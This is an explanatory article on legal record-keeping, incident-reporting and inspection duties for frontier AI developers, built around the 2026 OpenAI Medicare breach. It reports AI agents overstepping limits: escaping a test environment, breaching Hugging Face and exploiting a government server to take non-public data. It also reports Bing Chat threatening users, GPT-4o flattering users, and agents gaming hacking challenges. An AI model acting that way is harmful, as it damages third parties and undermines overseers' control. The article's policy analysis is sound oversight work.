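# Record-keeping and inspection duties for AI developers

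## What are record-keeping and inspection duties?

Record-keeping and inspection duties are legal obligations on a company to store specified information about its products, and to let a public authority examine that information and sometimes the product itself. Airlines, drug makers and banks have long worked under such duties. Governments are now extending them to AI developers, the companies that train AI models or put them on the market. (EU law calls such a company a provider.)

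Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, though there is no agreed cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best. EU law relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from March 2025. A model above the threshold counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its developer has extra safety duties. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

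In this setting, a record is information that a company collects so that others can later hold the company to account. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points to an older example in EU data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data and to show them to regulators if needed. Such duties are harder to apply to AI, partly because of what the product is and where it runs.

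### From a model to a deployed system

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. For each input, the model calculates the probability of every possible next fragment of text, and it builds a reply one fragment at a time. To make a product, the developer adds other parts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the main ones: a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every use; tools, such as a web browser or a payment account; and scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles inputs, checks outputs and connects the model to its tools. Filters may block dangerous requests or replies. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings.

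A developer can change how an AI system behaves without changing its weights. In May 2025, a modified system prompt led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record that identified only the model would not have shown that the prompt was the cause.

Most frontier models run on remote servers because few customers own the clusters of specialised chips needed to get answers at a useful speed. Hosting also lets the developer charge by use, watch for abuse, correct or withdraw a version for everyone at once, and keep the weights away from competitors and thieves. Models whose weights are withheld are called closed-weight models. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware, including a regulator, can run a copy.

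The servers may belong to the developer or to a cloud company, which rents out computing capacity and may sell access to another firm's model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, has served OpenAI's GPT-4o. Either way, the customer's software sends a request over the internet to an API, the interface through which outsiders reach the model. The host's software adds any standing instructions, runs any filters and passes the request to an available group of chips. The reply returns the same way. Two requests sent a minute apart may well run on different machines, none of which has to be in the customer's country.

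Through an API, a user sees the reply, how long it took, and whatever version name the host displays. Some hosts also return log probabilities, the scores used to choose each text fragment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared hosts in March 2025 and found that OpenAI returned up to twenty of these scores per fragment, while Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service returned none. A regulator with an ordinary account has the same access as any other customer and cannot see the weights, the filters or the history of changes.

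Even when a model has a fixed version name, outsiders can't easily check whether it has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 API addresses run by ten companies, and compared the scores returned. They found 37 suspected changes. Almost all affected models with published weights, and OpenAI's 19 addresses showed none, so the result is weak evidence that leading developers swap models quietly. It is better evidence that outsiders can establish little, because the method cannot tell a new model from new hardware or software. Only the host's own records could have shown which had changed, and when the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

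### One test, five duties

People often use "transparency" for five separate duties: to keep records, publish information, report incidents, produce documents on request, and admit inspectors. An invented case shows how they differ.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. Its staff build a simulated network, give the model hacking tools, switch off the safety filters and run forty attempts. The model gets in six times. The developer decides that its filters reduce the risk enough, switches them back on and releases the model a month later.

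A record-keeping duty requires the developer to store the exact model version, the tools and instructions, the transcripts of all forty attempts, the rule for scoring a success, and the name of whoever approved the release. The developer must keep these records for the retention period set by law, even if nobody outside the company ever reads them. A developer that deletes the transcripts in the second month has broken this duty, whether or not its model ever harms anyone.

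A duty to publish usually covers less, because anyone can read what is published. The developer might post a paragraph rating the model's hacking ability as "moderate" but leave out the transcripts of the forty attempts, which could teach an attacker something. Readers can later quote the paragraph against the company, but they can't use the transcripts to check it.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days under California's law, and within 72 hours under the New York law that takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Six break-ins on a simulated network are a test result and would not normally count as an incident. If the model leaves the simulation on the thirty-first attempt and enters a real firm's server, whether the developer must tell anyone depends on how the statute defines an incident. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when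 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach triggered no mandatory report. California's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and on what a model does outside an evaluation.

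The next duty is to hand over records when the regulator asks for them. An official who wonders what "moderate" means in the published paragraph might send a request for information, a formal demand for the results of every hacking test in the past year. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, used this power on 24 August 2026 to ask leading developers for details of their security practices. Ezell and colleagues propose the same division for incident reports, which would include redacted logs while the developer stored the complete ones for investigators who ask. These requests are limited because the official can read only what the developer wrote down and has to know enough to ask for it.

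An inspector can produce new evidence. In the invented case, she loads the stored copy of the model, repeats the test with better tools, and gets fifteen break-ins in forty attempts, where the developer counted six. She also asks the engineer who approved the release what he knew at the time. EU law lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, and Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the office can also interview employees.

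A legislature can impose any of these duties without the others, but some are of little use alone. An inspector can't rerun a test if the developer kept no copy of the tested model, and the public gains little from complete records if no law requires the developer to share them.

### Three kinds of record

The file on the forty attempts is a test record. Test records set out what the developer tried, on which version, by what method and with what result. Developers differ widely in how much of these records they share with outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from bare yes-or-no assurances to full internal reports with transcripts. It cites a case near the low end, in which OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the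 company's own.

Records of the deployed system list the model version, system prompt, tools and filters the public is using, along with the date and content of every change. They are most useful when something goes wrong for no obvious reason. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need a dated list of those changes to check that explanation. Such records also show how far an old test still applies. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system around the model changes.

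Usage logs are records that a system makes automatically while it runs. A full log holds each input and output, each action the system took through a tool, and the time and session of each. Logs are bulky and full of personal information, so companies limit how long they keep them. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

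Evidence that nobody logs is often lost for good. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of chip memory may not outlast a single request. The full text given to the model, including any documents the system fetched, is lost when the request ends unless someone has arranged to save it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer, where the people first harmed by an incident can't get them.

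Retention periods also differ. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which cover listed sensitive uses and certain regulated products, will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months. These rules do not apply yet; *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives the start dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), no provision on documents or logs obliges a provider to keep the exact version of the model available to run. A regulator could therefore hold a complete file on a model that no one can run any more. If lawmakers want tests repeated years later, they have to explicitly require a model snapshot, a stored copy of the exact version.

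### Inspection, audit and depth of access

In an audit, a qualified outside body checks a company's records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. The company often hires and pays the auditor. In an inspection, officials or experts they appoint use public authority to examine the company. They choose the questions, and the company cannot end the visit by ending a contract. By contrast, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's consent. Goyal and colleagues describe three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A legislature can also combine public authority with private auditing by ordering companies to hire auditors, as Illinois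 will from January 2027.

Examiners can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, because it at least yields evidence about the actual system. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity while it processes a request. The developer can provide this without handing over a copy, either on its premises or through a special API, while the weights stay on its own servers. Definitions of these terms vary. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean having the logs and prompts but not the weights, which is the usual position of a firm that rents a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also count training data as part of white-box access,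 while Charnock and colleagues treat it separately. A statute that promises "white-box access" without defining it therefore invites a dispute over what the inspector may see.

### What a lawmaker has to settle

Anyone drafting such a law must still answer four questions. The first is what the developer must keep and for how long, because a test file, a change record, a month of logs and a runnable snapshot differ greatly in cost and sensitivity. The second is where the developer must keep these records, because the developer, its servers and its users may be in three different countries. The third is who may inspect them, whether the regulator's own staff, experts it appoints, a hired auditor or some combination, and how much access to the model each may have. The fourth is what happens if the developer refuses. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of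 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fine is harder to collect when the company has no office, staff or money within the regulator's reach.

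## Why require records, and what are the objections?

The main reason to require records is that developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that this leaves only the companies making safety claims, or evaluators they hire to test the finished product, to check those claims.

Developers also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) observes that such a report would have helped other researchers but wasn't in the company's public-relations interest. The assistant couldn't directly hurt anyone, so little was lost without the report.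 A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's network would have far more reason to stay quiet. CNA reported in September 2026 that companies in the United States may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour they find in testing if it has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Waiting for evidence

Opponents of AI regulation often say governments should wait until they know more. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, he said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties.

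Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a ban. But they argue that it is a reason to require documentation, because the documents supply the missing evidence. Of the fifteen policy goals they propose, nine are requirements to document something, from risk assessments to the location of the computers used in training.

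The argument for requiring records is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't show which records are worth having. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making companies register large models "practically negligible". That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for years of logs full of personal conversations. The argument also depends on someone reading what developers keep.

A regulator that waits two years can still commission new tests, but it can't recreate a transcript that the developer has since deleted. The key evidence in a 2026 incident in Australia was a transcript that the developer happened to have kept.

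### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent, which was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

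There the agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. It obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login details.

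Nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion for almost eight weeks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face and began searching its old runs for similar incidents. OpenAI said the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August.

OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. About a week earlier, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Services Australia staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine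 days after OpenAI sent the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

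### What a retention duty would have changed

Services Australia could examine its own server, and it confirmed the flaw within a few days of learning where to look. The server's logs might have shown that someone used the flaw in June. They would not have shown that the intruder was an unreleased AI model being evaluated, what instructions it had received, which safeguards were missing, or why it moved on from the statistics agency to Medicare. Those facts matter for deciding who was at fault. A break-in by an agent that was looking up spending figures suggests a failure of control, but if someone told the agent to attack the server, it suggests a crime. OpenAI says the breach was accidental, and the evidence for that is in OpenAI's files.

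The date OpenAI found out also comes from the company's own documents. It took about four weeks to tell Australia if it learned of the breach in August, but it would have hidden the breach for twelve weeks if it had known in June. Assurances that nothing happened also depend on the developer's records. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no Australian case, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An outsider would need the transcripts to check that.

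A duty to retain records would not have changed events here, because OpenAI kept the relevant transcripts anyway, but it would have made keeping them a legal requirement instead of a matter of company policy. If OpenAI had deleted internal transcripts after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default with users' inputs and outputs in 2025, the transcript of the Medicare run would have been gone by 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI is now rechecking its agent tests back to November 2025, which it can do only where the records survive.

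A law that required logs only from deployed systems would not have covered this run, because the agent ran inside OpenAI during an evaluation of a model that the public could not use.

Retaining records would not, by itself, have shortened either delay. Between June and August, the transcript existed but nobody had identified it. Monitoring helps with that kind of delay because software or staff check runs as they happen. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had since added real-time alarms to its training runs, and that these had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Between August and September, OpenAI knew about the breach, but no Australian rule required it to disclose it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator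 after OpenAI breach*. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started on 12 August would have brought the news almost four weeks sooner. OpenAI has also been drafting its own incident-reporting framework, though Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough.

Retention would have helped in the investigation afterwards. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", and OpenAI could choose what to include. If Australian law had required the company to keep the full transcript and produce it on request, investigators could have compared it with the company's email. They would still have needed a way to make an American company comply.

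### Cost to small firms

OpenAI's search of its old runs gives an idea of what it can cost to examine records. Information Age reports that in the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaving agents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. At that rate, a month's search would cost over US$15 million. Storage is a separate expense that depends on what the law makes developers keep. Few start-ups could pay for such a search, but most would have less data to examine.

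Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is generally less of a burden than limits on what a company may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That reply works for those three companies, but for others the usual answer is to apply the duties only above a threshold. California's law, for example, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess certain catastrophic risks, CNA reports.

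Thresholds can cover too few developers or too many. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a frontier model and stay under a revenue threshold. A computing threshold would cover that laboratory, but it may also cover models that pose little danger, and Casper and colleagues concede that both cost and computing power can be poor proxies for risk. They defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is stronger for a short filing than for long-term storage of every log, so a legislature could reasonably set a low threshold for test files and a higher one for bulk logs.

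### Trade secrets

A complete test file may reveal how a developer trains its models, where its safeguards are weak, and how to bypass them, which would interest both competitors and attackers. The standard reply is that developers can be required to keep records without having to publish them. Casper and colleagues propose a redacted version of each document for the public and an unredacted one for the authorities.

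Developers have some reason to doubt that the second version would stay private. OpenAI emailed a confidential security notice to Services Australia, and *ABC News* obtained it within weeks. The minister then tabled the wider correspondence at a senator's request. These disclosures don't appear to have exposed any trade secrets, and the public had a strong interest in reading the correspondence. But they show that papers sent to a government may not stay private. Every duplicate copy also gives hackers another target. The risk is smaller if the developer stores the file itself and officials read it on the premises. A statute can also exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and make it an offence for officials to leak them.

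### Users' privacy

Usage logs contain people's medical worries, legal troubles and unsent letters, so a rule that stops a company from deleting them affects many people outside the company. A court in New York imposed such a rule on OpenAI in 2025. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers had brought similar claims. The publishers argued that ChatGPT could reproduce their articles, and that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might prove it.

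On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. It now had to keep those conversations, along with the "temporary" chats that users had been told would disappear. The order didn't affect ChatGPT's business and university editions, or API customers who had agreements that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI objected that it was being forced to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

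The order lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end it, and on 9 October Wang approved their agreement, which released OpenAI from preserving new logs after 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had flagged.

The parties then disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that decision in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI still had them because of its ordinary practices, not the preservation order.

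Privacy advocates can fairly conclude from this that once a company stores a conversation for one purpose, a court may order it to disclose the conversation for another, and the people who wrote it have little say. A retention law would create many more stores of conversations, but it could be much narrower than Wang's order, which covered almost every consumer conversation and had no end date. A legislature can set a retention period, limit the law to certain kinds of log, require companies to remove names, and restrict who may request the data and why.

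The privacy objection is also much weaker for the records that mattered in the Medicare case. That transcript came from an internal test, with no customer talking to the model. Keeping complete records of tests and training runs would expose far fewer private conversations than keeping everyone's chats. Some privacy risk would remain, because an agent that breaks into a server may copy other people's data into its transcript. The developer would then legally have to store what its agent had taken, and would need rules for sealing that part of the record.

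### Paperwork in place of safety

A company can complete all the required paperwork and still be dangerous. Kierans and colleagues give the example of nuclear power in Japan. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the country's oversight system encouraged what the researchers Juraku and Sugawara call "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and serious safety problems persisted even though procedures were formally in order.

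Kierans and colleagues conclude that developers need to produce better documents, which explain the trade-offs they made between risk and other goals and show that they looked for new dangers. Casper and colleagues rely more on outside pressure. They would let courts compare one developer's files with those of its competitors, so that a perfunctory risk assessment would look bad beside a serious one. Both proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that a documentation duty makes AI developers safer. The support for them comes from other industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, and the long use of documentation standards for aircraft software.

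Sceptics can also cite the Medicare case. If the law had required OpenAI only to "notify the government", the company might have complied by emailing a public inbox at 2.42 in the morning, and the prime minister's office would have been no better informed. The law can prevent this by specifying who must be notified and by when.

Some records are also harder than others to reduce to a formality. A developer can write a page about its safety culture without learning anything, but a transcript of what an agent did is the same whatever the developer's attitude. This is a reason to focus the duty on raw records and require fewer written statements. Raw records may become less informative, though. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and investigators use it to work out why a model did something. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own evaluations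 of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, found a substantial decline in how much this text can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Investigators could still see from a log of Astra's actions which server it entered.

### Candour and limited-use protection

If no law requires a record, the cautious course for a company is often to write nothing down, because honest internal memos can be used against it in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns businesses about this risk, giving the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw and so creates evidence for a later lawsuit. Ford's own documents helped the plaintiffs win *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over the Pinto's fuel tank that a California appeal court decided in 1981.

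Kierans and colleagues argue instead that good documentation lowers a developer's liability by showing that it took care. They add that a company can't defend itself merely by saying that its competitors kept no better records. In a 1932 American case, a court found the owners of a tugboat without a working radio receiver at fault even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The two views are compatible, because documentation helps a developer that was careful but hurts one that was careless. A company that doesn't yet know what its records will show may prefer not to keep them.

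A legal duty to keep records changes a developer's incentives, because a missing test file becomes an offence in itself. But the law can only demand categories of record, such as the transcripts of a hacking test or the name of whoever approved the release. It can't easily require an engineer to write down a private doubt about a test result, and a tougher regime may make her less willing to do so.

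In its final report in November 2026, Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a partial remedy, which was to extend the limited-use protection that Australian law already gives to some reports of cyber incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the law would require companies to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, such as an agent entering someone else's server. Regulators could not use that information to impose a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they found.

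If such a rule had been in force in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach, and no regulator could have fined it on the basis of its report. OpenAI would then have had one less reason to wait until it understood all the facts. But the government would have given up its best evidence. An independent investigation could have started with Services Australia's server, but investigators would soon have needed OpenAI's files to learn about the model, its instructions and what the company knew.

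A bill would therefore have to say whether the protection covers only the report or also any evidence a regulator finds by following it up. If it covers only the report, the regulator can read about the breach, demand the transcript and issue a fine based on it, so companies would have little reason to feel protected. If it also covers the follow-up evidence, a reckless developer could escape punishment for its worst conduct by reporting it promptly.

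The protection would also leave much of the original fear in place. As Piper Alderman describes it, the protection stops regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give to authorities. The engineer's email would stay in the company's own files, where someone suing the company could still seek it. Lawmakers could extend the protection to all the records that a developer must keep, but then no one could use those records to enforce the law.

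The Australian government has not committed to the committee's version. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's plan of 10 November for mandatory safety rules did not address limited-use protection. On the same day, the government accepted the recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, including one to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to get some protection if they report on time. All of this is still a proposal, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The case for protection is strongest for near misses, because nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about them and regulators would seldom want to fine companies for them. It is weaker for a break-in that has already affected someone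 else, particularly if the company has known about it for a month.

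## What should the records contain?

A test record should let an outsider work out what the developer tested, how hard its staff tried, what the model did, and how the developer reached its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a 28-item checklist for public reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the items suit any safety test, including the invented one in which a model broke into a simulated company network in six of forty attempts.

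### The model and its setup

The first entry should identify the exact model version, for example by name and timestamp. Developers often test a model before they finish training it, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that these earlier versions are often less capable than the released one. Without the identifier, a reader can't tell whether the result applies to the model now on sale. If the developer has also deleted the version it tested, nobody can compare the two.

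The record should also include the full text of the system instructions. An agent may receive instructions from the test, the scaffolding and the model's host. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards exactly what the agent saw. Suppose the model in the network test attacked a machine outside the target company. That would be alarming if its instructions ruled the machine out, but much less so if they told it to use any route it could find. A reader needs the instructions to tell which of these happened.

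A list of the model's tools, with a note of any that malfunctioned, helps a reader tell whether poor results came from a weak model or from a broken tool, such as a web browser. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by over 10 per cent.

The record should also state which safeguards were on. A test with the filters on shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, while a test with them off comes closer to showing what an attacker could get by getting round them. Refusals should be counted separately, because a grader may score them as failures and make the model look less capable than it is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by the UK's AI Security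 Institute that found a model refusing about 30 per cent of its tasks. Switching safeguards off doesn't always improve a model's results. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, so it is worth testing both ways and recording both results.

### Effort, settings and tasks

A model that fails a task with one prompt may succeed with another. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The record should describe the prompts that staff tried, any extra training, the scaffolding, and the hours they spent. It should also give the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept improving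 as testers raised the token limit tenfold and more. Without the limits, a reader can't tell whether a model that failed to break into a network lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for such details in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. None of the three companies fully described its elicitation. They may have had fuller notes internally, but readers could not tell from the reports whether they did.

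The records should include a separate entry for the task set, stating the number of tasks, how staff chose them, and what form of answer each task required. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a virology troubleshooting test in which OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. A reader who didn't know the answer format could have concluded from OpenAI's report that the newer model was no better at virology.

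### The number of runs

Suppose the developer strengthens its safeguards, repeats the network test fifty times and sees no break-ins. The true rate may still be well above zero. If the model breaks in with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no break-ins in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

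(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By this rule, fifty clean runs allow a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Five thousand clean runs lower the bound to about 0.06 per cent, which would still mean 600 break-ins in a million attempts.

Public test sets are often too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would have a 73 per cent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even a clean result on that set does not rule out a harmful response rate of one in 701.

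These bounds assume that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of real use. Fifty repeats of one break-in task reveal little about a different network. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers reporting zero or near-zero results had counted different things. It describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of one task, and a Gemini report in which a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. A reader can't put either count straight into the formula. A bare "0 per cent" is even less useful, because four failures in a thousand also round to zero. The record should therefore give the number of tasks, the attempts at each, and the exact count of failures.

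Reviewers may also miss some failures. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). Mohl and colleagues made this adjustment when they looked for flaws in the tests themselves, assuming that human reviewers would catch 80 per cent of flaws and automated scanners 50 per cent. To rule out a flaw rate of 5 per cent, they needed about 75 clean transcripts with human reviewers and 120 with scanners.

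### Transcripts, grading and discarded runs

A transcript should contain what the model received, each step it took, each tool's response, any reasoning it wrote out, and its final answer. Without one, a reader sees only whether the model passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent can fail by making a small typo or by deleting a whole branch of a project, and would get the same score either way. A pass can also be misleading, as when agents solved hacking challenges by finding the answers on blogs.

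Transcripts can also reveal that the test was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service test and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed the faulty tasks, the test's main score, the share of tasks that a model completed on all five tries, rose from an average of 20.8 to 40.0 per cent across 13 models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one ready-made agent's worked examples included real test questions, which the team discovered only after finishing its evaluations. A developer that deletes transcripts on release day loses the chance to find mistakes that may surface later.

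The record should show how the developer graded each run, including the scoring rules, the grader's decision and, if the grader was a model, its exact version. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family. Mohl and colleagues found that one of their scanners caught 93 per cent of the cases in which a model could pass by guessing, while another caught only 17 per cent of tool failures. An inspector can grade the runs again with a better method if the developer has kept the transcripts, but otherwise has to trust the original grades.

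The records should include every run, even those that crashed or that staff threw out, with the reason. Suppose a developer reports no break-ins in fifty runs, but it made sixty and dropped ten as technical faults. If the model broke in during three of those ten, the observed rate would be 5 per cent and the upper bound about 12 per cent, twice the bound implied by fifty clean runs. Developers have honest reasons to discard runs, such as a server failure, but nobody can check those reasons if the runs are missing from the records.

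### The decision

The last part of the file should record who judged the result, when, and against what threshold. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting the threshold before the test, because a company that sees the score first can choose a threshold that the model passes. They also want the developer to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements. Without these entries, a reader couldn't tell whether the company in the network test had defined six break-ins in forty as "moderate" before the test or only when the release date was near.

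Reed and colleagues found no specific conditions in any of the three 2025 reports that would have required the developer to abandon its conclusion. A law could require developers to record such conditions, because an official can easily check whether a dated threshold exists.

### Records of the deployed system

A test file describes a system at one moment, so the developer also needs a running history of what it deploys. Each entry should record when the model, instructions, tools or settings changed, what changed, who approved it, and which safety tests staff repeated. Because developers may give a new version to some users before others, each usage log needs to be labeled with the configuration that produced it, or an investigator won't know which version a harmed user was using.

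Changes to safeguards need the same detail. A filter typically scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so staff can let more dangerous requests through by raising it, without changing the model. If the history omits the new threshold, an investigator can't tell whether the filter was weaker on the day of an incident.

The history should begin before the public release, because developers put new models to work internally first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures about any model that a developer uses for privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Their definition includes models that the public can also use. They ask for four kinds of information:

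- **Capabilities:** how the internal model relates to the public ones, and where it is markedly more capable.
- **Usage:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, and how it has tested whether the model can evade that monitoring.
- **Governance:** who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

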